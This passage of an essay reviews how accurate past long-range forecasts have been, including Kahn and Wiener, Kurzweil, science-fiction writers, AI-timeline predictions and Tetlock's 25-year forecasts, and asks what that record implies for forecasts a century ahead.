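Agreeing on judges in advance, as Kurzweil and Kapor did for their bet, would hardly help with a forecast about 2116, because anyone chosen now would almost certainly be dead by then.

### Why there is little evidence beyond ten years

Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more when making grants. His main finding was that past forecasts are hard to learn from. Many were too vague to check, and others were precise but the records needed to check them were missing or contradictory. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so their calibration can't be measured. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they gave each prediction a 50% chance, but very overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

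Muehlhauser also found few exercises with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people or a simple extension of past trends. Incentives for accuracy were weak because, as far as he could tell, the organizers and funders of even the most famous exercises never checked the results.

Open Philanthropy paid for a new study to fill the gap, but the study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year. This led to some strange judgements, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

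The best modern research on forecasting mostly concerns short periods. In the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament of the 2010s, most questions closed within six months. According to unpublished results that Open Philanthropy reproduced, ordinary participants forecasting about a year before a question closed were no better than chance at picking the more likely answer. Superforecasters, the tournament's most accurate participants, did much better than chance and were about as good a year ahead as four months ahead. Their results are encouraging, but a year is only about 1% of the time between now and the early 22nd century.

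### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organization. They named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) recruited eight experts from industry and universities to grade the list of 100 forecasts. Each expert independently rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the expert wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 met this standard.

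The results varied greatly among the nine fields into which he sorted the list. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with 45% overall. The experts gave some of their highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellites broadcasting directly to homes. They gave their lowest to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

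In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay found a similar pattern when he looked back at the Hudson Institute's work. In his view, anyone who had projected the historical pace of progress forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living, and too little only in electronics. Kay also mentions automated department stores, which engineers could have built but the public didn't want. A list of such forecasts therefore mixes what people can build with what they will choose to use.

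Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive in time. If they were 92.5% sure of each one, their Brier score was about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each a 50% chance.

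Muehlhauser's verdict of huge overconfidence seems fair, even though Kahn and Wiener deny elsewhere in the book that they are trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. They added a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. The top of that range implies a probability of 83%, so they must have thought everything on the main list more likely than that. Even at 83% they would have scored 0.39. However, the experts disagreed about many of the vaguer forecasts, and nobody knows how well other informed people would have done in 1967.

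### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described a more recent exercise in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted to test people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right, and chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The company Arb Research searched their essays, books and interviews, but not their fiction, for predictions. It found material covering about a third of their non-fiction. The table includes only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

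| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Share correct, technology only | Share correct, difficult ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 41% | 6% |

Together the three were right 44% of the time, close to Albright's figure for Kahn and Wiener. The 44% excludes 69 predictions that the graders found ambiguous or considered near misses. If those all counted as wrong, it would fall to 37%.

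Some of the successes are impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books, but he also expected three-dimensional television inside transparent cubes. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983, but the only machines there that year were a few stationary landers.

The exercise is much weaker evidence about dates. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the average range of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 18 predictions with a definite outcome were dated, difficult and about technology alone. The writers got 11 of those right, but 18 is too few to show much about anyone's ability.

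Karnofsky calls the overall record mediocre but not hopeless. He has a stake in the answer, because he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics often reply that nobody can foresee such things. Dan Luu separately assessed old predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. According to the online summary *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he concluded that the record is quite bad and that this counts against current long-range predictions too.

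The disagreement is partly about which futurists to grade and partly about what counts as good. Karnofsky admits that there is no numerical standard for this and that readers have to judge how hard the predictions were. Two further studies from Muehlhauser's review found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, which are just as hard to interpret because forecasters can raise their rate by making safer predictions.

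### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, which make it possible to compare his accuracy at ranges of ten and twenty years. In 2010 he published his own assessment of 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 78% entirely correct, another 8% essentially correct, and only three predictions wrong.

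Other people graded Kurzweil's predictions much less generously. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a 2013 project organized by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers from two internet forums graded the statements in random order and rated about as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true.

The assessments differed for several reasons. Kurzweil was grading his own predictions and knew what he had meant by each one, whereas the volunteers had only his words. A reader commenting on the results of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that misunderstandings would usually count against him, since a random statement about the future is more likely to be false than true. A sympathetic grader could also accept a vague prediction that a strict one would reject. For example, if a product existed in 2009 but few people owned it, the grader had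 to decide whether the prediction required it to be common.

For these reasons, his 86% is too high to rely on, but the volunteers may have been wrong too. There were only nine of them, and they took part because they were interested in the subject.

The predictions for 2019 did far worse. Of the 34 volunteers, 24 graded all 105 predictions. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the ratings as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Many of the failures concerned virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images that people could mistake for someone in the room, and equipment that convincingly reproduced touch over the whole body.

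The share of Kurzweil's predictions that were at least weakly true fell from about half at ten years to about a quarter at twenty. Part of the fall may come from bolder predictions, since he described a much stranger world for 2019 than for 2009. Either way, he mostly expected things too soon. Fast computers, small screens and motion sensors existed by 2019, but engineers had not combined them into the products he described, or customers had not bought those products in large numbers. His forecasts for 2029 and 2045 depend on the same step from cheap computing to working systems.

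### AI that is always twenty years away

Kurzweil's predictions covered many technologies. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) studied only predictions about AI, using 257 statements that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected. Many were plans or conditional claims, such as the idea that people could build an AI by scanning a brain, and had no date to test. But 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction.

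People had been giving such dates since the early decades of AI research. If forecasters in 1970, 1990 and 2010 all say "in twenty years", they are predicting 1990, 2010 and 2030, and the event is no closer each time. The first two dates have already proved wrong. This suggests that forecasters paid too little attention to what researchers had learned in the meantime. It doesn't show that the latest forecast is wrong, because people who keep saying "in twenty years" will be right once if the event ever happens.

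Forecasters may also choose twenty years because it is near enough to interest readers and far enough away that they need not explain the missing steps. Selection could produce the same pattern, since a person who expects AI in 300 years has little reason to write about the date. For comparison, the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016, who did not have to volunteer a date in print, put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away.

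Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, and other writers took this as a sign that expertise in AI is useless for forecasting it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. When AI Impacts re-sorted the predictions, it found clear differences between groups. Researchers working specifically on general AI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did.

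The correction removes the evidence that experts have no special knowledge, but it does not show that they have any. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so experts may predict early dates because of a belief that drew them to the field rather than because of what they learned there.

A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five cases in detail. One was the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organizers thought a carefully chosen group could make significant progress on some of the main problems of AI in one summer.

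### Do people predict what they hope to live to see?

Kevin Kelly proposed that forecasters give early dates because people tend to date a technology they hope for just within their own lifetime. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to Kelly, Maes collected the dates colleagues gave for copying a human mind to a computer and found that they fell at about the time each person would turn seventy.

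If forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive shortly before they die, older forecasters should give earlier dates. Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date for AI with the forecaster's remaining life expectancy and found no cluster of dates just before the forecasters' expected deaths.

The distinction matters because almost anyone under 60 can expect to live another 20 years. Most people who say "in twenty years" will therefore appear to confirm the law, whatever their reasons.

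The best-known singularity dates only loosely fit the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people tend to predict favorable technologies will arrive just within their own lifetimes. Good was 84 at the end of the 20th century, his deadline for the ultraintelligent machine. Vinge, who died in 2024, would have turned 86 in 2030, his latest date. Moravec will turn 92 in 2040, his date for human-level AI, and Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity. These dates are late for an ordinary lifetime, although Kurzweil expects medicine to keep him alive. Itskov, who will be about 65 in 2045, fits the law better than any of them.

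Wishful thinking about escaping death can't explain the survey dates in the early 22nd century, because nearly all the neuroscientists who put even odds on human emulation by 2125 will be dead by then, unless medicine changes a great deal. Their dates could still be wrong for other reasons.

### Recent panels that expected too little

Most of the errors described so far came from expecting too much, but the most careful recent forecasters of AI have expected too little. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, hired professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%.

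The Forecasting Research Institute found the same error on a larger scale. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, it ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists in various risks made predictions for the following years and the rest of the century. In 2025 the institute checked some of these predictions against what had happened, looking at scores on three AI tests and at whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by July 2025.

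In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of only 9.7% that AI would do as well as it later did on four benchmarks, and AI specialists gave 24.6%. Superforecasters put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists put it at 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the score needed for gold.

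Outcomes that a well-calibrated group considers less than 10% likely should happen less than 10% of the time. One surprising advance in language models could account for the results of all four questions about the technology, so they are not independent tests. But superforecasters had earned their name on questions about politics and economics, most of which closed within months, and their skill did not carry over to AI over three years. People who knew the subject did better, though still badly.

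The institute's 2026 expert panel also looks too cautious. Within three weeks of the survey's opening, METR's new result for software tasks covered 84% of the rise the experts had expected by the end of the year.

These underestimates do not show that the same people's dates for full automation are too late, because the forecasts concerned computer tests with definite answers, and developers can train a system intensively on problems of that kind. Full automation also requires tasks unlike these, such as installing wiring or persuading a hospital to reorganize its work. The underestimates do match the older evidence, though. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were most accurate for computers and communication, and electronics was Kay's one example of progress faster than the trend. Forecasters have been most likely to overestimate progress that depends on large machines, living bodies or changes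 in how people live.

### The longest scored forecasts with probabilities

Only one study contains probability forecasts that look as far as 25 years ahead and whose deadlines have passed. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He asked how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he added questions on 40 possible border changes or secessions.

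Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. Some forecasters specialized in the subject, and the others were educated people from different fields. The table gives their Brier scores. The third column shows the score from giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

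| Subject and range | Share that happened | Score from using that share every time | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

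On 25-year forecasts, both groups still did better than the simple rule, which is good evidence that some things can be foreseen that far ahead. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that tested a weapon within 25 years and 9% to the rest. The other group gave 52% and 13%. Both groups were well calibrated, and the specialists' advantage came mostly from better distinguishing the countries that would test a weapon from those that would not.

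Specialist knowledge did not improve forecasts about borders, and errors in those forecasts grew 2.5 times as fast as errors in forecasts about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this may be because engineers know exactly what it takes to build a bomb, while political scientists have no comparable knowledge of what makes a border move.

The evidence is slight. The nuclear results depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and on 15 specialists who spent about a minute on each country. The forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these defects and see the study as a reason to conduct better ones.

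They also projected how errors would grow beyond 25 years. On this projection, border forecasts become no better than saying 50% every time after a little more than 50 years, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that at 100 years. But saying 50% is a very low standard for rare events. At 25 years, giving every country the same 12% chance scored 0.10, against 0.25 for saying 50%. The projection also rests on just three forecast ranges, so its values for 100 years are not very reliable.

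In 1997 Tetlock asked one question that reached a century ahead, about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The nuclear specialists gave average probabilities of 5%, 11%, 29% and 40%. The other forecasters gave 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%. Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores so far. But the two groups' forecasts for 2047 and 2097 are almost the same, so the specialists' better record doesn't help anyone choose between them.

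The answers also allow a check on consistency. If the risk is the same every year, the specialists' 11% chance in 25 years adds up to 37% in 100 years, close to their answer of 40%. The others' 18% adds up to 55%, well above their answer of 42%. People often underestimate how quickly small risks accumulate, so a forecaster can judge the near future correctly and still give too low a probability at long range. The check is approximate because it uses group averages and the yearly risk could change.

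### What carries over to a range of 75 to 100 years

There seems to be no scored set of probability forecasts at this range. A few individual predictions come close to it. Von Foerster and colleagues' population curve pointed to a date 66 years ahead but failed well before then. After almost a century, Keynes has proved right about income and wrong about working hours. Nobody can measure calibration from cases like these, because they were chosen for being famous.

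Building a proper record of forecasting accuracy would take a long time, because the outcomes wouldn't be known until around 2125. Even if forecasters were perfectly calibrated and gave each of 100 independent forecasts a 50% chance, luck could easily produce anything from 40 to 60 successes. Forecasts about AI, robots and brain scanning depend on some of the same discoveries, so 100 of them would provide much less information than 100 independent ones.

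Of the problems with these forecasts, overconfidence is the most likely to recur at longer range. Kahn and Wiener expected too much and the 2022 panel expected too little, but both gave very low probabilities to what happened. Their errors don't show whether a date of 2116 or 2125 should be moved earlier or later, but they suggest allowing a wider range on both sides, especially since errors in Tetlock's study were larger for forecasts further ahead on both subjects.

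*Futurism's Track Record*, an online note based on reading many old predictions, suggests that futurists have judged what is possible better than when it would arrive or how it would affect society. The note reports impressions rather than a count, but Kurzweil's results and those of the science-fiction writers are consistent with them. If the note is right, a forecast that people will be able to emulate a human brain deserves more trust than its predicted date.

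Averaging many people's forecasts also helps. In Tetlock's study it brought the largest improvement at 25 years, because individual errors partly cancelled out. Averaging can't remove an error that everybody shares. If most neuroscientists underestimate what AI will do for their field, or most AI researchers underestimate how hard plumbing is for robots, surveying more of them will make the average more precise without correcting it.

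Accuracy also seems to depend on the field. Computing has tended to meet or exceed expectations, while forecasts about bodies and large machines have tended to fail. On that evidence alone, a date for automating office work is more likely to be too late than a date for automating all work, and a date for mind uploading is more likely to be too early. But this record comes from a time when people did all the research. If AI systems take over much of it, progress in biology and robotics could speed up, and the past difference between fields would be a poor guide.

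The wording of the surveys limits how well their forecasts can be tested, however long one waits. If a neuroscientist gives human emulation a 50% chance by 2125, the squared error will be 0.25 whether or not it happens. The same person's 10% chance by 2075 is a better test, because the squared error will be 0.81 if someone has emulated a human by then and 0.01 if not. Forecasts for simpler animals can be checked much sooner. Those for the roundworm start to come due in 2035, when many of the 2024 respondents could still be working.
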